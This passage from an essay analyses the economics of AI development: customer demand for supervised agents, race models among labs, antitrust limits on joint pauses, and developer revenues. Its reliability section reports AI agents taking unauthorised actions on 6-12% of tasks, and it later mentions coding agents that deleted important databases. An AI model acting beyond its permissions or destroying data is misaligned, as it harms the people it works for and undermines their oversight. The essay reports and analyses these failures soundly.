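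They prefer to limit what a system can do and monitor it for trouble, rather than have people approve every action. Like Gwern, they think that requiring approval for everything destroys much of the benefit of automation, and that the human either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe system. Under the limits they prefer, a payments agent might settle any invoice under $500 from a known supplier, refer larger ones to a manager, and shut down automatically if it makes more than 200 payments in an hour. That agent would act autonomously most of the time, so the product they expect customers to buy is less restricted than a supervised tool.

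The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks may fail on the same 20% every time or on a different 20% each time, and a customer can plan around the first pattern much more easily. According to Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap*, reliability lagged well behind accuracy, and some aspects of it did not improve at all as models became more advanced. GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as taking unauthorised actions, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%. The inconsistency also shows up in casual use. In Fortune's *AI agents are getting more capable but reliability is lagging* (2026), the reporter watched an Anthropic agent struggle to sort data in a spreadsheet and later build a sophisticated budget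 forecast without apparent difficulty.

Newer models have since replaced both models the paper tested, so it matters how the commercial argument changes as the error rate falls. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 of labour per task and each violation costs $1,000 to fix. A supervisor costs $20 per task and catches five out of six violations.

| Violation rate | Average gain per task, unsupervised | Average gain per task, supervised |
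|---|---|---|
| 6% | −$10 | $20 |
| 2.4% | $26 | $26 |
| 1% | $40 | $28 |

With these figures, supervision saves money as long as violations occur on more than 2.4% of tasks. If each violation cost $10,000, that threshold would fall to 0.24%. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should hold longest in work where violations are very expensive, such as medicine, and could fail quite soon where they are cheap. The argument also assumes that the buyer bears the full cost of violations. If half of the $1,000 cost of each violation fell on other people, the buyer would stop paying for supervision once the rate fell below 4.8%.

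### When safety pays

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets often fail to reward safety. American steamboat operators, mining companies and meatpackers all competed at times by neglecting it. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger, and the companies didn't bear most of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor say this competition ended when regulation made the companies bear it.

They contrast two recent industries. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was reportedly the most cautious, had the best safety record and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was set to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the authors were unsure how much its approach would cost it. They believe that safety helped cause commercial success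 in this industry, because when a car hits a pedestrian, everyone can see which car did it and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. They see a similar effect in aviation, where regulators have held AI to existing safety standards and can penalise airlines and manufacturers that fall short.

Social media companies face much weaker pressure. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do. It is very hard to show that a particular design decision caused a particular person's distress. Meanwhile, competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations.

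Self-driving cars support the customer position less than they first appear to. Four companies are a small sample. More importantly, Cruise fell behind largely because regulators took away its licence, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, although they describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful". The example shows that safety can be profitable when harm is easy to trace and somebody has the power to stop an unsafe company from operating. It doesn't show that customers would have punished Cruise if regulators hadn't acted. Transport has also had more than a century to develop its standards, and in the early decades of the car people did not think of safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

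A general-purpose agent can cause harm that customers notice and harm that they don't. If it deletes a company's customer database, the company will notice within hours and may cancel its contract. If it slightly misjudges thousands of job applicants, perhaps nobody will ever find out. A developer that responds only to customer complaints will fix the first problem but may never learn of the second.

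Narayanan and Kapoor also name an exception that closely fits the largest developers. A company could be so big that its failure would come too late to help anyone. They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They see this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. But if only a few companies can afford to train foundation models, as *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests, some concentration is a normal result of how the industry works.

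### Supervision as AI improves

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied their argument to programming, where AI has advanced furthest. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI now writes much of the code. They expect people to keep the other two parts, with engineers directing AI much as a crane operator directs a crane.

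Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents increased the lines of code these programmers wrote eightfold, but the software they released by only 30%. If eight times as much code means that the writing went eight times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that writing code originally took about 26% of the time spent on the job. Even if writing code took no time, output would then be only 36% above its original level.

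Supervising coding agents is hard work. The programmer Simon Willison reports that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. In one dataset, programmers kept only 44% of the code that agents produced. When people accepted an agent's code without reviewing it, they introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working without AI. Customers who care about software quality therefore have good reason to pay for supervision at present.

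But the same evidence gives developers a reason to automate the rest of the job. If about three quarters of an engineer's original work was deciding and checking, a system that could do that part would be worth far more than one that wrote code even faster. In *Import AI 447*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an economics paper that leads to a similar tension (Clark, 2026). By his summary, the paper concludes that when machines do most tasks, people's ability to control and benefit from the economy depends on how well they use their limited capacity to monitor and verify AI agents. Companies usually look for ways to use less of a scarce resource, which gives them a reason to reduce their reliance on human checking.

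Narayanan and Kapoor reply that as AI learns to make a decision well, the decision stops giving any company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They also argue that society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, even if the technical barriers disappear. The second reply may well be right, but it doesn't show that customers want supervision. They would be buying it because the law required it, and a developer that built what they paid for would depend on politicians to keep the requirement in place.

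Some critics say that companies won't pay for human control, and point to coding agents that deleted important databases. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such stories spread because the behaviour is so unusual. They admit that nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised use of AI for high-stakes work is increasing, so for now their claim that these cases are rare rests mostly on their reading of the profession.

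Other replies concern the future more than the present. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it similar to earlier technologies. Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, thinks the main disagreement is over AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in a September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulations and slow-moving organisations. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they also describe an August 2026 piece as early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That is compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress, since a tool can help researchers a great deal without replacing them.

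The guide adds that companies were somewhat reluctantly coming to accept that success might depend on building useful products and helping customers adopt them. It cites OpenAI's emphasis on usability in GPT-5 and the engineers OpenAI sent to work with the tractor maker John Deere. This suggests that customers influence what developers sell, but a company can improve its products to pay for its pursuit of AGI. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus describes both ambitions together.

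Customers who keep a person in charge may still leave that person with little to do. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* refers to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives could defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. Drexler expected such executives to keep their positions, while Ngo expected companies to stop paying for them. The need for someone to answer for the decisions could justify keeping them, but it is a better reason for a government to require a human chief executive than for shareholders to want one.

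## The case that rivalry makes firms build at an expected loss

A developer whose customers wanted only supervised services might still build something more dangerous if it expected a competitor to do so anyway. It could have good reason to build the system even if it believed its shareholders would be better off if nobody did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

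### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms can each race to build a powerful system or hold back. The winner earns 100, and a disaster costs each firm 250, whoever causes it. If only one firm races, the chance of disaster is 20%. If both race, the chance rises to 30%, and each firm wins half the time.

A firm that races alone earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = 30 on average, while its rival loses 0.2 × 250 = 50. If both race, each gets 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 250 = −40. If neither races, both get 0.

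| Cost of disaster to each firm | The firm's choice | Result if the rival holds back | Result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Hold back | 0 | −50 |
| 250 | Race | 30 | −40 |
| 1,000 | Hold back | 0 | −200 |
| 1,000 | Race | −120 | −265 |

When a disaster costs 250, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields an average of 30 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −40 instead of −50 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms race and each loses 40 on average, though each would have had 0 if both had held back. When a disaster costs 1,000, each firm does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither races.

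Rivalry alone is therefore not enough to make firms build at a loss. If a firm's rival is already racing, joining in gives the firm a 70% chance of half the prize, an expected gain of 35, but raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. The firm joins if a tenth of the disaster cost is less than 35, so the cost must be below 350.

That calculation depends on how much of the loss the owners count as theirs. A disaster might cause the firm's owners a loss of 1,000, counting harm to their health, their families and their other investments. But if the board considers only the value of the shares, which limited liability keeps from falling below zero, it may count a loss of only 250 and decide to race.

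The calculation also depends on how much risk one more entrant adds. If the second firm adds none, the chance of disaster stays at 20% whether or not it joins, and joining brings it half of a prize. It would join even if it stood to lose a million in a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for the timing of deployment. The risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody. In the two-firm example, though, the risk cancels out only for a firm that expects its rival to race, because a firm whose rival is holding back would create the whole risk itself.

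### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Later work on AI races builds on this model. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

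A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative.

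When *µ* and *e* both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk increases when teams know more about each other. If two teams with the same *µ* and *e* can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. They also found that adding teams, which usually increases the danger, can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

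In this model some team always builds the AI, so although the model explains why teams might neglect safety, it doesn't show whether they would prefer that nobody had raced.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses that question with a model in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom.

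They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of the pool on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. To see why this might happen, take an invented example in which an industry has 100 units of computing power and spends half of it on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that half. With two firms, each has 25 units in speed, and a firm that moves one unit from safety to speed raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With ten firms, each has five units in speed, and the same move raises a firm's chance from 10% to almost 12%. The small firm also has less reason to keep that unit in safety, because its own precautions matter only if it wins, and it is less likely to win.

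The paper identifies a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect to lose by it. In smaller markets, they expect to gain. Extending the two-firm example shows how this happens. In this version, the prize is still 100 and the disaster cost is still 250, but one firm alone runs a 5% risk and each additional firm adds two percentage points.

| Firms racing | Chance of disaster | Average result for each | Average result for one that drops out |
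|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 82.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 29 | −12.5 |
| 3 | 9% | 7.8 | −17.5 |
| 4 | 11% | −5.3 | −22.5 |
| 10 | 23% | −49.8 | −52.5 |

The critical size here is three firms. With four to 13 firms, each loses on average but would lose more by dropping out. Wioletta Dziuda gave the same reason in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, her university's school of public policy: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

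This could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster while spending billions on development. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, her co-author, added that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a constraint on everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. That fits Anthropic's statement that it would accept a slower pace for the whole industry but would not slow down alone. But a company exaggerating the danger to win rules that burdened its competitors could take the same position, so the combination of warnings and investment is only weak evidence for the model.

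In the model, several policies can help, but only under some conditions. Consolidation reduces the pressure to hurry by reducing the number of firms. Limiting resources is less predictable, because giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on its danger reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on both safety and capability. When there are many competitors, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

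The reversal probably comes from the value of time. Firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry partly to get the gain sooner, which matters less to well-resourced firms because they will get there soon anyway. If firms expect to lose, they benefit from delay, and this restrains them a little, but extra resources bring AGI so close that there is little time left to preserve. If this is right, a government that capped computing power might make a race between two firms slower but more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

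A firm can also benefit from committing to more safety if its rivals believe the commitment, because they then slow down too and everyone may end up better off. This wouldn't work in the two-firm example, where a firm that knew its rival was going to hold back would race and collect 30. It can work when firms choose how fast to build, not just whether to race, because a firm with a slower rival has less need to hurry. According to UChicago Harris, a cautious public project could have a similar effect by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

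Speed and safety are less distinct in practice than in the NBER model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work is hard to separate from product improvements, and that fierce competition should produce a good deal of safety work for many kinds of accident. For example, an agent that deletes fewer databases is easier to sell. The paper describes neglect in research on rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The NBER model probably describes precautions against rare catastrophes much better than it describes ordinary reliability.

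### Two rivals or many

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), which one of the NBER paper's authors wrote a year earlier, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each firm decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser limits make a firm's product stronger, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the loosest limits any firm chooses. A firm that is stricter than its most reckless rival weakens its product without making anybody safer, so all the firms end up equally reckless.

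Polborn agrees that a single developer would be more careful than two competing ones. But in his model, adding further competitors reduces the danger, as long as firms don't value winning too highly. With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat them all, while a catastrophe is just as fatal to the firm. Suppose winning is worth only a tenth of what a firm would lose in a catastrophe, and a product 1% stronger than a single rival's wins 57% of the time. For one simple form of the risk, his formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two firms, 32% with five and 21% with ten. If that product wins only 51% of the time, the chances fall to about 7%, 4% and 3%.

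These figures are for the least dangerous stable outcome. An outcome where every firm is completely reckless is also always stable, because no firm can reduce the risk by becoming careful alone.

The two models differ mainly in what they treat as scarce. In the 2026 paper, firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas in the earlier one, restraint only reduces a firm's competitive strength. If ten developers merged into two, the race would become safer in the 2026 model and more dangerous in the earlier one. Real developers are short of chips, which supports the 2026 model, but they also release products whose permissions they could tighten at little direct cost, which fits the earlier one.

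Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition can also slow firms down, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments instead of running its own. Waiting makes sense only if the first failure is small enough for others to learn from.

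### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone can enforce it, because each side would do better by breaking it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the race to superhuman AI often has a different structure. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit otherwise.

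Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival holds back, building has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By their own estimates, they should prefer a joint pause to winning if they think a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

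The essay assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. Under that assumption, the two-firm example with a disaster cost of 1,000 is also a stag hunt. If its rival holds back, a firm gets 0 by holding back and −120 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −200 by holding back and −160 by racing. Both firms can stay at 0 as long as each trusts the other to hold back, but if trust fails they will both race.

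The threshold depends a good deal on how much a leader values winning. One reader of the essay objected that a leader might see rapid progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If a leader values victory as much as they fear catastrophe, the threshold is 50%, so a 10% risk leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the dilemma for broader reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing underestimate the dangers, may overestimate the prize, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right about the last point, a firm can't treat its rival's choice as fixed, which is how the tables above present it.

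Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model countries instead of firms. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. They assume that one country will certainly develop AGI, so countries can choose how fast to go but not whether AGI is built.

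Fudenberg and Koh examine what firms need in order to cooperate when the game is a stag hunt. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Developing it further raises profits but risks a disaster that wipes out both firms, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop no later than the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even to a firm whose rival was not advancing.

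Cooperation becomes harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The first firm to stop falls behind while the danger continues, and if detection takes too long, both may race forever. Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop is a greater obstacle. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, racing brings disaster after an average of one year, if we take the unit of time to be a year. If detection takes two years on average, their formulas imply that both firms race to certain disaster when each puts the chance that its rival would ever stop below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may either both stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, two firms that are willing to stop become less likely to race forever as that chance rises.

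Those thresholds are low because the disaster is so close that a firm gives up little by stopping. If the danger were more remote, firms would need more trust to stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although many Americans describe the race as already under way. An American developer that expected China to race might try to get there first, and so give China a reason to start racing.

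### The belief that one's own firm is safer

In the models above, competing firms mostly have the same view of the risks. But a developer's leaders may think their own system would be safer than a rival's, and race to keep the rival from winning.

Suppose again that a disaster costs each firm 1,000, that only the winner's system can cause one, and that winning is worth 90. A firm thinks its own system carries a 10% risk of disaster and its rival's 30%. If it stays out of the race, it expects to lose 300. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose 155. It would not build the system if the rival held back, because it would expect to lose 10 by building alone. But it joins once the rival starts, and believes that doing so makes the world safer.

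The rival may also believe that its own system is the safer of the two, in which case at least one firm is wrong. If both systems in fact carry a 30% risk, each firm loses 265 on average, after entering the race partly for the sake of safety.

Even a firm that is as careful as it believes may not reduce the danger. In Polborn's model, the most reckless product determines the risk, so a careful entrant can't lower it. A careful firm helps only if its win keeps the rival's system from doing harm, perhaps because the firm takes the market before the rival is ready or gains influence over regulation.

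The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* claims that Anthropic thinks this way. It says the company's safety policy rests on controls that only responsible developers like Anthropic can implement safely, and that the regulation Anthropic helped shape looks like a general version of what the company already does. This is a critic's interpretation, and whether Anthropic is safer is a separate question. But a developer's belief in its own caution and its commercial interest can each lead it to support the same policy, so it is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for its managers, to tell which is motivating it.

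*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests treating lab leaders as basically rational people who believe that winning the race amounts to deciding humanity's fate. Such leaders would have high enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, even if they bore their competitors no ill will, because losing would mean leaving the future to someone they trusted less.

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this promise as recognition of the danger of a race late in AGI development. However, OpenAI would have to judge that its competitor met the description, and a company that believed it was the safest developer might never do so.

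### Agreements between rivals and antitrust law

If every leading developer would prefer a joint pause, the obvious solution is to agree on one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

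Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding against their customers, makes a private agreement between labs risky. Felstead lists several ways labs could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause is the hardest to defend, because cartels also agree to produce less. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means a court won't consider their benefits. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A March 2026 analysis in Lawfare proposed that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission signal that they would apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research.

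The monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh consider important raises a second legal problem. To verify a pause, developers would probably have to disclose something about their training runs and plans, and Felstead says that sharing competitively sensitive information is an antitrust concern. An outside inspector could reduce the problem by telling each company only whether the others had complied.

Legal uncertainty may already have limited cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only released ones. The Lawfare analysis, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, suggested that antitrust concerns might hinder joint work on unreleased models. The two agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Just Security points out that an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. In February 2026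 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity, which are categories of cooperation that the agencies would agree not to challenge.

Some companies wanted more than that and approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.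 In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already agreeing to slow down, at the possible expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The suspicion is reasonable even if the danger is real. In the first two-firm example, a pact to hold back improves each firm's average result from −40 to 0. A pact to stop cutting prices would also make both firms richer, so we can tell little about an agreement's purpose from their enthusiasm for it, and more from its terms. If developers paused only a defined kind of dangerous training and kept competing on price and existing products, customers would lose much less than under a general slowdown.

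How much safety cooperation antitrust law prevents is disputed. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing principles can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation or whether it needs special protection. If Miller is right, antitrust law explains why developers haven't agreed to pause together, but not why they have done so little of the easier work, such as testing each other's unreleased models.

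A lawful pact would still bind only the companies that joined it. If two developers held back in the first example while a third raced, each of the two would lose 50 on average and have a reason to resume racing. According to a later piece in Lawfare, one leading company has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. On those terms, any developer near the frontier, including one in China that American law doesn't reach, could keep the race going by refusing.

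## The case that belief in AGI, more than profit, drives the labs

The value of winning is an assumption in a model of a race, but the leaders and backers of real companies decide what winning is worth to them, and they may want AGI for reasons that no customer would pay for. People who think belief drives the labs argue that a company that cared only about customers' money would have moved toward advertising, office software and cheap small models. In their view, AGI remains the goal because founders are convinced it is important, investors hope to own part of it, and talking about it brings money and influence.

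### Founders before customers

OpenAI chose its goal years before it had anything to sell. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) begins with a spring 2019 interview in which a journalist asked Sam Altman how the company would make money. He said he had "no idea". He had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said he meant it.

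In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft instead. A company mainly seeking revenue wouldn't usually see building a product as a change of focus.

In *Supremacy* (2024), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tells a similar story about Altman and Demis Hassabis. Both wanted AGI before they had a business, and neither could pay for the necessary computing power alone. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, then spent years trying and failing to get it more independence. Altman turned to Microsoft. In Olson's account, the founders' ambitions led them to large corporations, whose interests then shaped what the labs did. So the founders' belief in AGI doesn't fully explain the labs'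 later behaviour.

Merchant is more suspicious of OpenAI's original aims, arguing that it was partly a way for Altman and Elon Musk to hold back Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. His message fits the view that rivalry drives the labs at least as well as the view that belief in AGI does.

Merchant accepts that many people at OpenAI sincerely believe in the risks of AI, but considers this immaterial because the warnings help sell the product either way. Sincerity still helps predict what a company will do. A founder who believes in AGI may keep pursuing it after it stops attracting money, while one who only finds the idea useful will not.

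### What the story is worth

Merchant found that OpenAI used the term "AGI" most often at crucial points in its fundraising. By early 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. They made AGI central to the company's charter in April 2018, created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and put "beneficial AGI" in the headline of the Microsoft announcement that July.

The timing is weak evidence of salesmanship, because people who sincerely thought AGI would cost billions would also talk about it when asking for billions. If the talk of AGI were mainly a pitch, Anthropic should have emphasized it in the prospectus for one of the largest share sales in history. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission, but that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The prospectus is only a partial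 test, because buyers of public shares may prefer a calmer story than venture capitalists do.

The AI Now Institute, the research group that published Merchant's report, extended the argument to regulation in 2025, saying that the promise of AGI makes the industry's current path look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harm AI already causes. Future benefits can also seem to justify present harm. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate, reasoning that people were not going to coordinate on climate change anyway and that AGI therefore had the best chance of solving the problem.

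The institute thinks fear of AGI can have the same effect, because it encourages the idea that America must build the technology before China does. But leaders who fear AGI also ask the government to do more, as Dario Amodei did when he signed the July 2026 statement on slowing development. Some officials suspected that the companies were really seeking protection from competitors. That would still be a commercial motive, but a different one from avoiding regulation.

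If talk of AGI attracts capital, pursuing AGI can be profitable even when customers have no interest in it. Suppose a lab could earn $1 billion a year from office software, and investors would value that business at $20 billion but a lab that promised AGI at $150 billion. The lab's founders and early backers would have a strong financial reason to promise AGI, and could sell some of their shares long before anyone knew whether the lab could build it. Only the investors would need to believe in AGI, and the founders could be motivated entirely by money.

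Belief in AGI and the pursuit of profit overlap even in how AGI has been defined. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits, which the AI Now Institute calls a "straightforwardly commercial logic".

### Good enough for most customers

The practical argument for the belief position is that most companies need only simple models. A retailer that sorts a million emails a month might pay $200 for a small model that misfiles 3% of them, or $10,000 for a large one that misfiles 1%. The large model would prevent 20,000 mistakes for an extra $9,800, or 49 cents each. If correcting a misfiled email costs 10 cents of a clerk's time, the retailer should buy the small model and ignore later improvements to the large one.

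Larger models also bring diminishing returns. The AI Now Institute cites the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who wrote that under the standard scaling laws, doubling computing power does not double a model's capability. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That survey came before the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, and it concerned AGI, not sales. A developer can profit from a larger model that falls far short of AGI. Revenue doesn't have to fall as technical returns diminish, especially for agents. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without error 36% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time. The retailer would hardly notice that improvement, but a software company using agents for long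 tasks might pay a good deal for it.

So the argument depends on how much of the demand resembles the retailer's. Azhar found that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that most spending follows the newest models. But a cheap small model released in the spring also counts as new, and customers may switch to a new version because it costs no more than the old one. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't publish the number of tokens it processes, or its revenue and cost per token. So outsiders can't easily tell how much of its income depends on having the most capable model.

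### What the developers earn

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion between January and September 2026, about seven times its revenue for all of 2025, according to figures Strauss and O'Reilly took from its filings. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's latest results from its amended prospectus. The figures for OpenAI come from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal and summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

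| Developer and quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Adjusted operating result ($ billion) | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | 11.6 | about 2.2 | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | 17.0 | about 2.5 | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | 6.7 | −10.1 | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | 10.0 | −10.9 | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out share-based pay and some charitable donations. Counting these costs, it made an operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business) of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The second quarter was its only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

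The revenue figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But this accounting difference is too small to explain the difference in losses. OpenAI spent more than $2 for each dollar it earned in the third quarter, on the adjusted measure.

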